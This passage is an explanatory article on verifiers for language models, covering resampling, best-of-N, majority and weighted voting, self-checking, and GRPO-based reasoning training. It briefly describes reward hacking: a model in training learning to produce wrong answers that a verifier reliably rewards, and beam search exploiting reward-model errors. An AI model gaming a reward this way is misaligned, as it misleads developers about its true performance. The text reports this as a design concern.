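# Verifiers at inference and in training: resampling compared with reasoning-model post-training

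## What is a verifier, and where can it act on a language model?

A verifier is a program or model that accepts, rejects or scores a language model's answer. It can be a script that runs a generated computer program against a list of tests, or a second language model instructed to grade the first one's answer. Developers use verifiers when a model answers questions and when it is being trained. In resampling, a system draws several answers to a user's question from the same model and uses a verifier to choose which one to return. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the verifier's results serve as the reward during training, so that the model itself learns to give better answers. RLVR is the main way of making reasoning models, which write a long stretch of reasoning before they answer.

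### How a language model produces a response

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To produce a response, software picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating until it picks an end marker. Because the picks are random, the same question can get a different response each time. Each complete response is called a sample. A setting called temperature controls how much the samples vary. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, and at higher settings it picks less likely tokens more often.

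A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before its final answer. This reasoning matters because the model reads its own earlier tokens, so it can use a result it has written in the next step. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a 6-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. It solved 20.6% of problems when it wrote out its working and 5.2% when it gave only the answer.

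The probabilities depend on the network's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. Post-training covers all later changes to the weights. It usually includes training the model to imitate example answers, and often reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, each response receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-reward responses more probable. Inference means using the trained model to answer questions, and the weights stay fixed.

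The policy is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses. The base model is that model before the reinforcement learning under discussion. Some authors use "base model" only for a network that has had no training beyond pretraining, as Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) do for GPT-4 in *Let's Verify Step by Step*.

### The kinds of verifier

An answer checker compares the model's final answer with a reference answer, which is a correct answer supplied in advance. The simplest checkers accept only an identical string of characters, so they reject correct answers written in a different form. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) gives the example of "2 hours" and "120 minutes". Better checkers test whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent. They still have to find the answer in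 the response, so developers often require the model to put it in a box or after a fixed phrase.

For computer code, the usual verifier is a set of unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and check its outputs against the expected ones. A program can pass every test and still fail on an input the tests don't cover. Proof checkers such as Lean are much stricter, because they accept a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) call this type of verifier an oracle, because it never accepts a wrong solution. They class unit tests and language-model judges as imperfect.

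Reward models are neural networks trained to score responses. An outcome reward model gives one score to a whole response. Its training labels are easy to collect when final answers are easy to check, but they are slightly noisy because a solution with faulty reasoning can reach the right answer and be labeled correct. A process reward model scores every step. Lightman and colleagues trained one on 800,000 human labels for individual steps in mathematical solutions, and they scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct. A ten-step solution with a probability of 95% at each step would score about 60%.

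A language-model judge is a general-purpose model prompted to give a verdict. It typically writes some reasoning first, whereas a conventional reward model only outputs a number. Judges also differ in the information they receive. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), the judge received the question, the model's answer and the reference answer, so it had to do little more than flexibly match the two answers. The judge in *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) had a far harder task because it received only the question and the response. Its prompt included an instruction to choose "incorrect" if it could not tell.

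Developers also chain verifiers together. The reward in *SearchArt* (2026), a system for training search agents, starts with fixed rules such as exact match and numerical agreement. If those are inconclusive, a judge compares the answer with the reference. The judge handles paraphrases, translations and alternative names, but makes the reward less stable.

| Verifier | What it examines | What each new question requires |
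|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | The final answer | A reference answer |
| Unit tests | The behaviour of a program | Tests with expected results |
| Proof checker | Every step of a formal proof | A formal statement of the claim |
| Outcome reward model | The response as a whole | Nothing further, once trained |
| Process reward model | Each step of the reasoning | Nothing further, once trained |
| Language-model judge | The answer, the reasoning or both | Nothing, or a reference answer if the prompt includes one |

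The right-hand column determines where a verifier can be used. People usually ask questions because they don't have the answer, so an answer checker is of little use at that point. This problem is easy to miss on benchmarks because they come with answer keys. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) counted three of their five benchmarks as having automatic verifiers: one of formal proofs and two of programming tasks. The other two are sets of mathematical word problems, where a system without the answer key needs another way to choose among its answers. Open-ended requests are harder still because they often lack both a unique correct answer and any rule for checking one, which leaves human preferences or learned scores (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*).

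### Ranking candidates, or accepting and rejecting them

Some verifiers return a yes or a no, and others return a score. A yes-or-no verifier judges each candidate on its own and may reject all of them, in which case the system can draw more samples or decline to answer. A system that ranks candidates by score returns the top one even if all of them are wrong. This method is called best-of-N, where N is the number of answers drawn.

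Stroebl and colleagues reserve the word "verification" for accepting or rejecting answers, though they concede that many papers also call rankers verifiers. The wider usage is more convenient because a threshold can turn any score into a decision, for example by accepting every answer that scores above 0.8 and rejecting the rest. Raising the threshold lets through fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones.

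### Measuring the model and the verifier

Pass@1 is the probability that a single sampled answer is correct. Pass@k, also called coverage, is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p on each independent sample, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

Pass@k counts a question as solved if any of k samples is correct, whether or not the system could pick out the correct one. It is the score a perfect verifier would achieve. If a model is right on 20% of samples for a question, its pass@1 is 20% and its pass@10 is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

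The formula holds for one question, or for many questions of equal difficulty, and real benchmarks are nothing like that. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the figures for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. The model is right 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten samples would give a coverage of 96%, but the measured solve rates give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems. To measure pass@k, researchers therefore work question by question. They draw n samples, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones and compute

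$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

which is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain at least one correct answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that the obvious shortcut, putting the observed share of correct samples into the first formula, gives estimates that are too low on average.

Verifiers need their own measures. The true positive rate is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct.

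Suppose that the base model is right on 20% of samples, and that the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 samples:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Precision is 180/260, or about 69%. This may look low for a verifier that gives the right verdict nine times out of ten, but wrong answers outnumber correct ones by four to one, so even a small leak among them adds up. Precision therefore depends on the model as well as the verifier. If the same verifier checked a model that was right half the time, precision would be 90%. On questions that the model gets right only 2% of the time it would be about 16%. (Brown and colleagues use "precision" for something else, namely how often a method manages to identify the correct samples in a collection.)

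### Fixed weights or changed weights

Resampling does not change the model's weights. In the example, the model is still correct on 20% of samples after verification, so any improvement comes from choosing among them. Each new question needs new samples and another round of verification.

RLVR changes the model's weights. The policy writes several responses to each training question, the verifier grades them, and the training algorithm makes the successful ones more probable. The aim is to raise the 20% itself. After training, the model can answer a new question with a single response and no verifier. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reported that this kind of training raised one model's pass@1 on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

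This difference in timing also affects which verifiers are available. Developers can choose training questions that have reference answers or good tests, then apply the trained model to questions that have neither. A resampling system has to judge answers to whatever the user asks. But if some type of wrong answer reliably earns a reward, a model in training can learn to produce it, which a fixed model can't do. A false positive that a model can learn to trigger is an exploitable error. For this reason, DeepSeek-AI avoided neural reward models on reasoning tasks and relied on answer matching and test cases.

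A developer can use the same verifier for both purposes. Lightman and colleagues describe reinforcement learning and search over samples as two uses of the same reward model, but their experiments tested only the search.

### From school mathematics to reasoning modes

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained verifiers for GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school mathematics problems. They drew 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each one by whether its final answer was correct, and trained a second model to predict the labels. At test time the system ranked 100 new solutions and returned the best, which raised accuracy by about as much as making the model 30 times larger. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model trained by large-scale reinforcement learning to make better use of a long chain of thought. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), gave results but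 few details of the method. In 2025 DeepSeek-AI published a full training method, which used a reward based on simple rules. According to Raschka's *Building Reasoning Models from the Ground Up* (2026), almost all current language models were reasoning models or offered a reasoning mode by October 2026.

### Two meanings of "test-time compute"

Test-time compute literally means all the computation spent on answering a question, whether it goes into many samples or one long response, but many writers use the term for only one of these. Cobbe and colleagues varied "test time compute" by changing the number of solutions for the verifier to rank. OpenAI used the same phrase for the time that o1 spends "thinking", which in practice means a longer chain of thought. Later papers often distinguish parallel scaling (more samples) from sequential scaling (a longer response), but they differ on which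 is standard. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes sequential scaling as dominant, while *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) calls repeated sampling the most common form.

A claim that "more test-time compute helps" can therefore refer to either method or both. On the 2024 AIME, o1 averaged 74% with one sample per problem, 83% with a majority vote among 64 samples, and 93% when a learned scoring function re-ranked 1,000 samples. Every sample includes a long chain of thought, so the 93% result took about a thousand times as much compute as the 74% result.

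## How does a verifier select answers at inference?

A resampling system returns a correct answer only if the model writes at least one correct candidate and the system then picks a correct one. In symbols,

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{a correct candidate exists})\times P(\text{the system selects one}\mid\text{one exists}).$$

Coverage is the chance that at least one sampled candidate is correct, and it rises with every extra sample. The chance of selecting a correct candidate depends on the verifier and on how the system uses its verdicts, and it can fall as the number of wrong candidates grows.

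### Accepting and rejecting answers

The simplest procedure is to resample until the verifier accepts something:

1. Draw one answer from the model.
2. Run the verifier on it.
3. If the verifier accepts, return the answer. Otherwise go back to step 1.

Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, show that sampling until the verifier accepts an answer takes 1/s draws on average, where s is the chance that the verifier accepts a random sample. In the running example, the verifier accepts 260 of every 1,000 samples, so s is 0.26 and the search averages just under four draws. The answer it returns is correct 69% of the time, which is the verifier's precision.

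Drawing answers one at a time is slow, so a system may draw N answers in parallel and choose at random among the accepted ones. Iyengar gives an exact formula for how often this succeeds. Let a be the chance that a sample is both correct and accepted, which is 0.18 in the example.

To derive the formula, put the N candidates in a random order and return the first one that the verifier accepts. Since every order is equally likely, this is the same as choosing at random among the accepted candidates. The verifier rejects all N with probability (1 − s)^N, so the system finds something to return with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. All we know about the returned candidate is that the verifier accepted it, so it is correct with probability a/s. Multiplying the two gives

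$$S_N=\frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

The formula assumes that samples for the same question are independent, and it counts a batch with no accepted answer as a failure.

In the example, success rises from 0.18 with one sample to 0.48 with four and 0.69 with 16, while coverage rises from 0.20 to 0.59 to 0.97. Sampling beyond 16 adds almost nothing, because success can't exceed a/s, or 0.69. Nearly every batch of 16 contains a correct answer, but most also contain a wrong answer that the verifier accepts.

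With one sample, using the verifier lowers success from 0.20 to 0.18, because it can only reject answers, including some correct ones. Iyengar measured this on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software issues for models to fix, using a language-model judge to estimate the probability that each fix was right. With one attempt per issue, discarding every fix that scored below 0.5 cut the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%. A system can avoid this loss by returning a rejected answer when it has no other, but only about 3% of rejected answers in the running example are correct, so the system should abstain if a wrong answer is worse than none.

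Like the formula for pass@k, this one applies to a single question, and plugging in an average over many questions can give the wrong result. Suppose the model is right on 40% of samples for half the questions and never right on the other half. The average is still 20%, but with 16 samples the system answers 86% of the easier half correctly and none of the impossible half, or 43% overall instead of 69%. On the impossible half, the verifier accepts at least one wrong answer in 81% of batches. Resampling until the verifier accepts an answer takes an average of about 2.4 draws on the easier questions and ten on the impossible ones, so an answer accepted after many rejections is less likely to be correct.

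### Returning the highest-scoring answer

Best-of-N returns the highest-scoring of N answers instead of a random accepted one. Iyengar shows that as N grows, the success rate approaches the precision at the very top of the score range, which can be higher or lower than the average precision of all accepted answers.

Two versions of the running example show the difference. In both, the verifier still accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, but it now also gives a few accepted answers a top score, and the system breaks ties at random. In the reliable version, 60 of every 1,000 samples get the top score, and 57 of those are correct. In the unreliable version, 30 of every 1,000 get it, and only 10 of those are correct, perhaps because the verifier overrates a certain kind of polished mistake.

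| Samples | Coverage | Random choice among accepted | Highest score, reliable top | Highest score, unreliable top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| 16 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.35 |

In the unreliable version, the success rate peaks at about 0.60 with ten or eleven samples and then falls. Larger batches are more likely to contain one of the overrated wrong answers, and best-of-N picks that answer whenever it alone has the highest score.

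Picking the top-scoring answer did better than the alternatives on two benchmarks and worse on a third. On SWE-Bench Verified, Iyengar found that returning the top-scoring fix beat every acceptance threshold tested by at least 4.4 percentage points with 16 attempts. He also tested Weaver, a system that combines many weak verifiers into one score. On MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, picking the answer with the top Weaver score gave 86–93% accuracy, compared with about 81% for choosing among answers that language-model judges accepted. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it gave about 43%, compared with 46–49% from a single judge call per answer.

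### Voting, with and without a verifier

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, needs no verifier. The system samples N responses, extracts their final answers, groups equivalent answers and returns the most common one. This only works when answers are short enough to compare, so it suits a numerical problem better than an essay.

In the running example, the result of the vote depends on how the 80% of samples that are wrong are distributed. If no single wrong answer exceeds 5%, the correct answer wins with its 20%. But if 30% of samples make the same mistake, that mistake wins, and drawing more samples makes the wrong result more certain. Once the vote has settled on the model's most common answer, more samples don't improve it.

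In 2024, Brown and colleagues showed that the accuracy of selected answers can fall far behind coverage. They drew 10,000 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each of 128 MATH problems. Coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. They also selected answers by majority voting, best-of-N with a reward model, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Iyengar recalculated majority voting from the same samples and got about 43%.

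The correct answers that these methods missed were probably not lucky guesses. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of thought that led to correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and judged over 90% of them to be sound. This held even for problems the model rarely solved, so a better verifier would have had sound reasoning to detect.

Weighted voting combines the two signals. Where a majority vote counts how often each answer appears, a weighted vote adds up the verifier's scores for it:

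$$\text{chosen answer}=\arg\max_x \sum_{i:\,x_i=x} r_i,$$

where x_i is the final answer of sample i and r_i is its score. Suppose that answer A appears five times with a score of 0.3 each time, B appears twice with 0.9, and C appears once with 0.95. Majority voting returns A and best-of-N returns C. Weighted voting returns B, whose total of 1.8 beats 1.5 for A and 0.95 for C.

Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, compared these rules on a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. They trained a much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to score its answers. With 32 samples per question, the accuracy (%) was:

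| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 67.0 | 51.9 | 56.9 |
| Majority vote | 83.4 | 66.6 | 63.5 |
| Best-of-32 | 79.1 | 60.8 | 63.9 |
| Weighted vote | 85.6 | 68.8 | 65.0 |

Most of the gain comes from voting, and the verifier adds only about two points. Using the verifier alone to pick the best of 32 samples does worse than voting on both AIME exams. *Putting the Value Back in RL* (2025) also found that weighted voting beat both plain voting and best-of-N on AIME 2024 with at least eight samples.

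*Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result for a weaker reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. Majority voting was the worst method on all five mathematics benchmarks. Combining votes with the scores of a 7-billion-parameter process reward model was also less accurate on every benchmark than using the scores alone. In one problem, a small verifier gave its highest score to the only correct answer among 16, but weighted voting ranked that answer lower because it had only one vote.

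The most likely explanation for the disagreement is how often the correct answer is in the minority. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) separated cases where most samples were wrong from cases where most were correct. On Countdown, a number puzzle, majority voting chose a wrong answer for 24.7% of the puzzles whose 32 samples included both right and wrong answers, while a learned verifier did so for 3.1%. When most samples were correct, voting was already almost perfect and the verifier added nothing.

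A verifier that can overrule the majority vote also has to keep the vote's answer when it is correct. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) tested this on planning tasks, in which a model arranges software tools into a workflow. In 181 cases, the majority choice was wrong but a correct workflow ranked in the top three. The verifier selected the correct one in 90 of these cases, compared with 66 expected from random choice. Across all the cases, however, it overturned correct choices more often than it fixed wrong ones.

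Kim and colleagues address this by letting the verifier learn how much agreement should count. Their verifier takes the generating model's internal representations of all the candidates together as input, so it can use both how many candidates agree and the content of each answer. On AMC 12, another American mathematics competition, it reached 58.7% with 64 samples, compared with 55.2% for the best method that scored answers separately. The advantage was consistent only with 16 or more samples.

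### Searching one step at a time

All the methods so far wait for complete answers. A process reward model can score a partial solution, so a system can drop unpromising attempts early and spend the compute on better ones. The usual method is beam search. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses this version:

1. Keep four partial solutions.
2. Write several possible next steps for each one (4, 8 or 12 in the experiments).
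3. Score all the extended solutions with the process reward model.
4. Keep the best four and repeat until the solutions are complete.

The paper's best process reward model, trained on both step labels and final outcomes, beat one trained only on final outcomes by 4.9 points on MATH-500, with 12 continuations per partial solution.

The standard earlier study, by Snell, Lee and colleagues (2025), is *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Parameters*. They tested PaLM 2-S*, a Google model, on 500 MATH problems. To train a process reward model without human labels, they completed solutions many times from each intermediate step and used the share of completions that reached the right answer as the step's target score. They then compared a weighted form of best-of-N, beam search and lookahead search, which writes k further steps before scoring each option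 and so uses k + 1 times as much compute.

Beam search was the most accurate with few samples but fell behind best-of-N as the number grew towards 256. Lookahead search generally did worse than either with the same compute. Beam search did better than best-of-N on moderately hard questions, but its accuracy on easy questions fell with more compute. No method made much progress on the hardest fifth of questions.

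The decline on easy questions resembles the unreliable column in the table above. Beam search selects for a high score at every step, so it exploits the reward model's mistakes more than best-of-N does. Snell and colleagues found that beam search sometimes produced repetitive steps with little content, or solutions only one or two steps long. Selection alone was enough to cause these errors, since the weights never changed.

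They then chose the search method according to each question's difficulty. This nearly matched best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the compute (for example, 16 samples instead of 64). That comparison excludes the compute used to estimate difficulty, which took 2,048 samples per question.

### When a model checks its own samples

A developer without a trained verifier can ask the model to check its own answers. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, tested this at a large scale with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 Google model. For each question they:

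1. drew 200 answers.
2. had the model check each answer up to 50 times. In each check it rewrote the answer as a theorem with lemmas and proofs, looked for errors and gave a yes-or-no verdict.
3. averaged the verdicts and returned the answer with the highest average.
4. broke near-ties by having the model compare the leading answers in pairs, 100 times per pair.

The number of questions answered correctly was:

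| Benchmark | One sample | Majority of 200 | Self-checking of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, second exam (15 questions) | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 104 | 118 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 97 |

Each figure comes from a single run, and the AIME exam has only 15 questions, so the precise gains are uncertain. On one of those questions, checking could identify a correct answer that voting would miss. Of the 200 answers, 124 gave the same wrong result and only one was correct. The correct answer got an average score of 98%, while none of the 124 scored above 36%.

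Zhao and colleagues also found that drawing more answers made selection more accurate, even among questions with at least one correct candidate (the reliable column of the table above). One would expect the opposite, since a larger batch contains more wrong answers that the verifier might accept. Their explanation is that correct answers vary in quality, and a larger batch is more likely to include one that is clearly written and easy to check.

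The result depended on much more than asking the model whether an answer was right. Without the paired comparisons, self-checking solved 457 MATH problems, three fewer than the majority vote. Leaving out the rewriting step raised the error rates on a set of AIME answers from 7% to 11–12%. Zhao and colleagues also built a test from cases that had caused trouble in their experiments, and gave it to other models with only a short instruction. GPT-4o recognised 31% of the wrong answers as wrong, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 22.5%, and the reasoning model o1-preview 68.8%. Guessing would have scored 20%.

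Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, found that simpler self-checking did not help a newer model. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 answers to each question and then scored them. On OlympiadBench, a set of 674 olympiad problems, picking the highest-scoring answer gave 62.2% accuracy, below the 65.4% from a majority vote. A perfect selector would have reached 79.1%. Liu's explanation is that a model repeats its own mistakes, both when it answers again and when it checks.

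Liu instead had three other models answer each question once, without seeing the candidates. The system then chose the candidate that matched the most common answer among the four models. This raised accuracy on OlympiadBench to 72.6%, because models trained separately tend to make different mistakes. The method fails when the models make the same mistake. All the models gave the same wrong answer on 3% of GPQA questions, but on none of the AIME questions.

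Part of this gain may come from the other models being better at the questions, not from better selection. On AIME 2024, the consensus answer was right 70% of the time, although even a perfect selector choosing from Qwen's candidates could have got only 56.7%. Liu's comparisons of panels with matched accuracy suggest that independent errors matter as well. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) notes that on questions about videos, too, a verifier can beat the majority vote just by being better at answering the question. The paper separates the two effects by also measuring how much each verifier gains from seeing the candidates. Some gains from selection remained, including 7.94 points over majority voting on one benchmark.

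### Dividing compute between sampling and checking

Every check uses compute that could have produced another answer. A verifier that writes out its reasoning uses an especially large amount, because each check can be as long as the answer. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 200 answers with 50 full checks each would cost about $650 per AIME question. Discarding weak candidates after ten checks would reduce this to about $200, and using a cheaper model as the checker would reduce it to $12.

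A verifier that outputs only a score uses much less compute than one that writes out its reasoning. In Montgomery and colleagues' experiment, scoring 32 answers took 2% as much compute as writing them, while checking each answer once with a verifier that wrote out its reasoning took over 50% more compute than writing the answers. Combining scores with votes therefore gave better accuracy on small and medium compute budgets, and written checks did better only once extra samples had stopped helping much. The compute needed for scoring is still falling. In *HSRM*, Li and Zhu (2026) built a verifier with about 2 million parameters that reuses the internal representations the model computed while writing its answer. It matched or beat a text-reading verifier with 55 million parameters in 15 of 16 comparisons.

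Checking an answer several times and taking the majority verdict helps only if the errors differ from one check to the next. In the running example, if each answer gets three checks with independent errors, the true positive rate rises from 90% to 97% and the false positive rate falls from 10% to 3%, which raises the ceiling on success from 69% to 90%. If every check repeats the first verdict, the ceiling stays at 69% and checking takes three times as much compute.

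Extra checks can even do harm. Let T_k be the true positive rate when the system takes the majority of k checks, and F_k the false positive rate. Iyengar shows that k checks lower the ceiling exactly when

$$\frac{F_k}{F_1}>\frac{T_k}{T_1},$$

that is, when they increase the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones.

He tested this with verdicts from eight language-model judges, choosing one at random for each check. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the judges. Going from one check to nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. The proportional increase was larger for wrong answers, and overall success barely changed. On GPQA, where the judges' errors varied more, nine checks cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised success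 by 4.8 points with 64 samples.

Different models also tend to fail on the same problems, which limits the value of combining their samples. Combining samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on MATH added 1.6 points, compared with the about 5 points expected if the two models failed independently.

Because the best split varies so much, Iyengar proposes measuring it with a method called SPLIT. The method takes a small set of questions with known answers and typically draws 8 to 64 samples for each. From these it estimates how difficult the questions are, how often the verifier is wrong, and how strongly the errors are correlated. It then uses the success formula to predict the result of each way to divide the budget, and picks the best.

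On new questions, SPLIT scored 0.02 to 0.8 points below the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule lost 2.5 points or more in at least one case. Using the budget for samples with one check each lost only 0.1 points on MATH-500 but 2.6 on GPQA. Always using nine checks lost 1.7 and 3.8 points, respectively. SPLIT depends on test questions that resemble the real ones, and developers must repeat the measurements when they change the model.

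The formula also shows when to stop sampling. If the system chooses at random among accepted answers, drawing more samples after the verifier accepts one can't improve the chance of choosing a correct answer. In simulations on competitive programming problems, stopping at the first accepted answer used 5–25% less compute with about the same success rate. Using the saved compute on problems that still had no accepted answer raised the success rate by about half a percentage point.

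## How does a verifier's reward train a reasoning model?

Like resampling, RLVR starts by sampling several answers and using a verifier to check each one. A training algorithm then uses the results to adjust the model's weights and discards the answers without giving them to a user. The sampling is therefore useful only if the model responds better to later questions.

### One training step

A training step goes as follows:

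1. Take a batch of questions whose answers the verifier can check.
2. Sample a group of responses to each question from the current policy.
3. Run the verifier on every response and record a reward, typically 1 for correct and 0 for wrong.
4. Compare each reward with the rest of its group. This gives the response an advantage, which is positive if it did better than the group's average and negative if it did worse.
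5. Adjust the weights so that tokens in responses with positive advantages become more probable, and tokens in responses with negative advantages less probable.
6. Return to step 1 with the updated policy.

The best-known public example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek-AI trained from a pretrained model by this method alone. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, each of the 10,400 updates used 32 questions with 16 responses per question, so the policy generated more than five million responses during training, with no worked solutions to imitate.

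### Turning rewards into advantages

DeepSeek-AI used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For a group of responses to one question, let μ be the mean reward and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. If response i has reward r_i, its advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Take a group of eight responses with two correct, which is a common result for a model that is right on 20% of samples, and suppose for now that the verifier makes no mistakes. The mean reward is 0.25. The standard deviation is

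$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times 0.75^2+6\times 0.25^2}{8}}=0.433.$$

Each correct response therefore gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. Other groups of eight give:

| Correct responses | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
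| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

A rare success gets a large positive advantage, and a rare failure gets a large negative one. When all eight responses get the same reward, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero, as in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026).) The policy learns nothing about the question from such a group, although the responses took just as much compute to generate.

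Responses in a group often all receive the same reward when questions are too hard or too easy. If the policy is right 20% of the time, 17% of groups of eight contain no correct response. If it is right 1% of the time, 92% of groups contain none. If it is right 95% of the time, two thirds of groups are entirely correct. Developers therefore look for questions that the policy solves some of the time. Manning's *Reasoning & Inference-Time Scaling*, a textbook chapter, describes training only on problems that the model solves 20–80% of the time as a common practice. Since the problems in that range change as the policy improves, some systems also filter during training. The system in *Olmo 3* (2025) drops every group with identical rewards and samples more groups to keep the batch size constant.

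The starting model also has to be good enough to succeed occasionally. DeepSeek-AI first tried models with 7 and 16 billion parameters and got no meaningful improvement on AIME, then succeeded with models of 32 billion or more. That threshold depends on the model and the task. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) used GRPO to make a model with only 0.8 billion parameters better at answering questions with a search tool.

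### Changing the probabilities

GRPO gives each token t in response i the value

$$L_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}.$$

It averages these values over the tokens of each response, then over the responses in the group, and finally over the questions:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\text{mean}_i\big(\text{mean}_t\,L_{i,t}\big)\Big].$$

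This average is the objective, and training adjusts the weights θ to increase it. The ratio ρ compares the probability of a token, o_{i,t}, under the current weights with its probability under the weights that wrote the response, given the question q and the tokens before it:

$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})}.$$

If the advantage is positive, increasing ρ increases the objective, so training makes the token more probable at that point in the response. If it is negative, training makes the token less probable. (Averaging over a response's tokens spreads the effect more thinly over long responses, which can bias how long they become.)

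The ratio is needed because training usually makes several updates from one set of responses. For R1-Zero, the policy generated 8,192 responses at a time, and the software split them into 16 batches with one update each. By the last update, the policy differed slightly from the one that had generated the responses.

The clip function limits how far these updates can go. Suppose a token had a probability of 10% when the policy wrote it, and ε is 0.2. The objective stops rising once the probability reaches 12% if the advantage is positive, or 8% if it is negative. Past those limits the token has no gradient, and *Clipping Bottleneck* (2026) points out that training therefore discards whatever it could still have learned from that token.

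DeepSeek-AI found that a low ε cut off updates for too many tokens and reduced performance, while a high ε could make training unstable. In the first reinforcement-learning stage for R1, it set ε to 10, so a token's probability could grow elevenfold before the limit applied. Another popular change, from a GRPO variant called DAPO, is to raise only the upper limit. With ε at 0.2, a token's probability can rise only from 1% to 1.2% on one batch, so the model is slow to learn unusual steps that succeed.

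The last term, βD, penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy, which is a saved earlier version. D is u − ln u − 1, where u is the reference policy's probability for the token divided by the current policy's. It is zero when the two probabilities match and positive otherwise. *DeepSeekMath* used a β of 0.04. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek-AI reduced β to 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 updates. *Olmo 3* omits the penalty and reports no resulting instability.

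GRPO's main advantage over PPO, the earlier standard algorithm, is that it needs one fewer network. Both subtract an expected reward from the actual one, but PPO trains a second network, typically as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward from a partial response. This is difficult for long reasoning because the model may later revise what it has written. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, which roughly halves training memory and compute, according to *Small Search Agents*. In DeepSeek-AI's comparison on MATH, PPO did much worse than GRPO with a common default setting but nearly matched it after careful tuning.

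### Which part of the response earned the reward?

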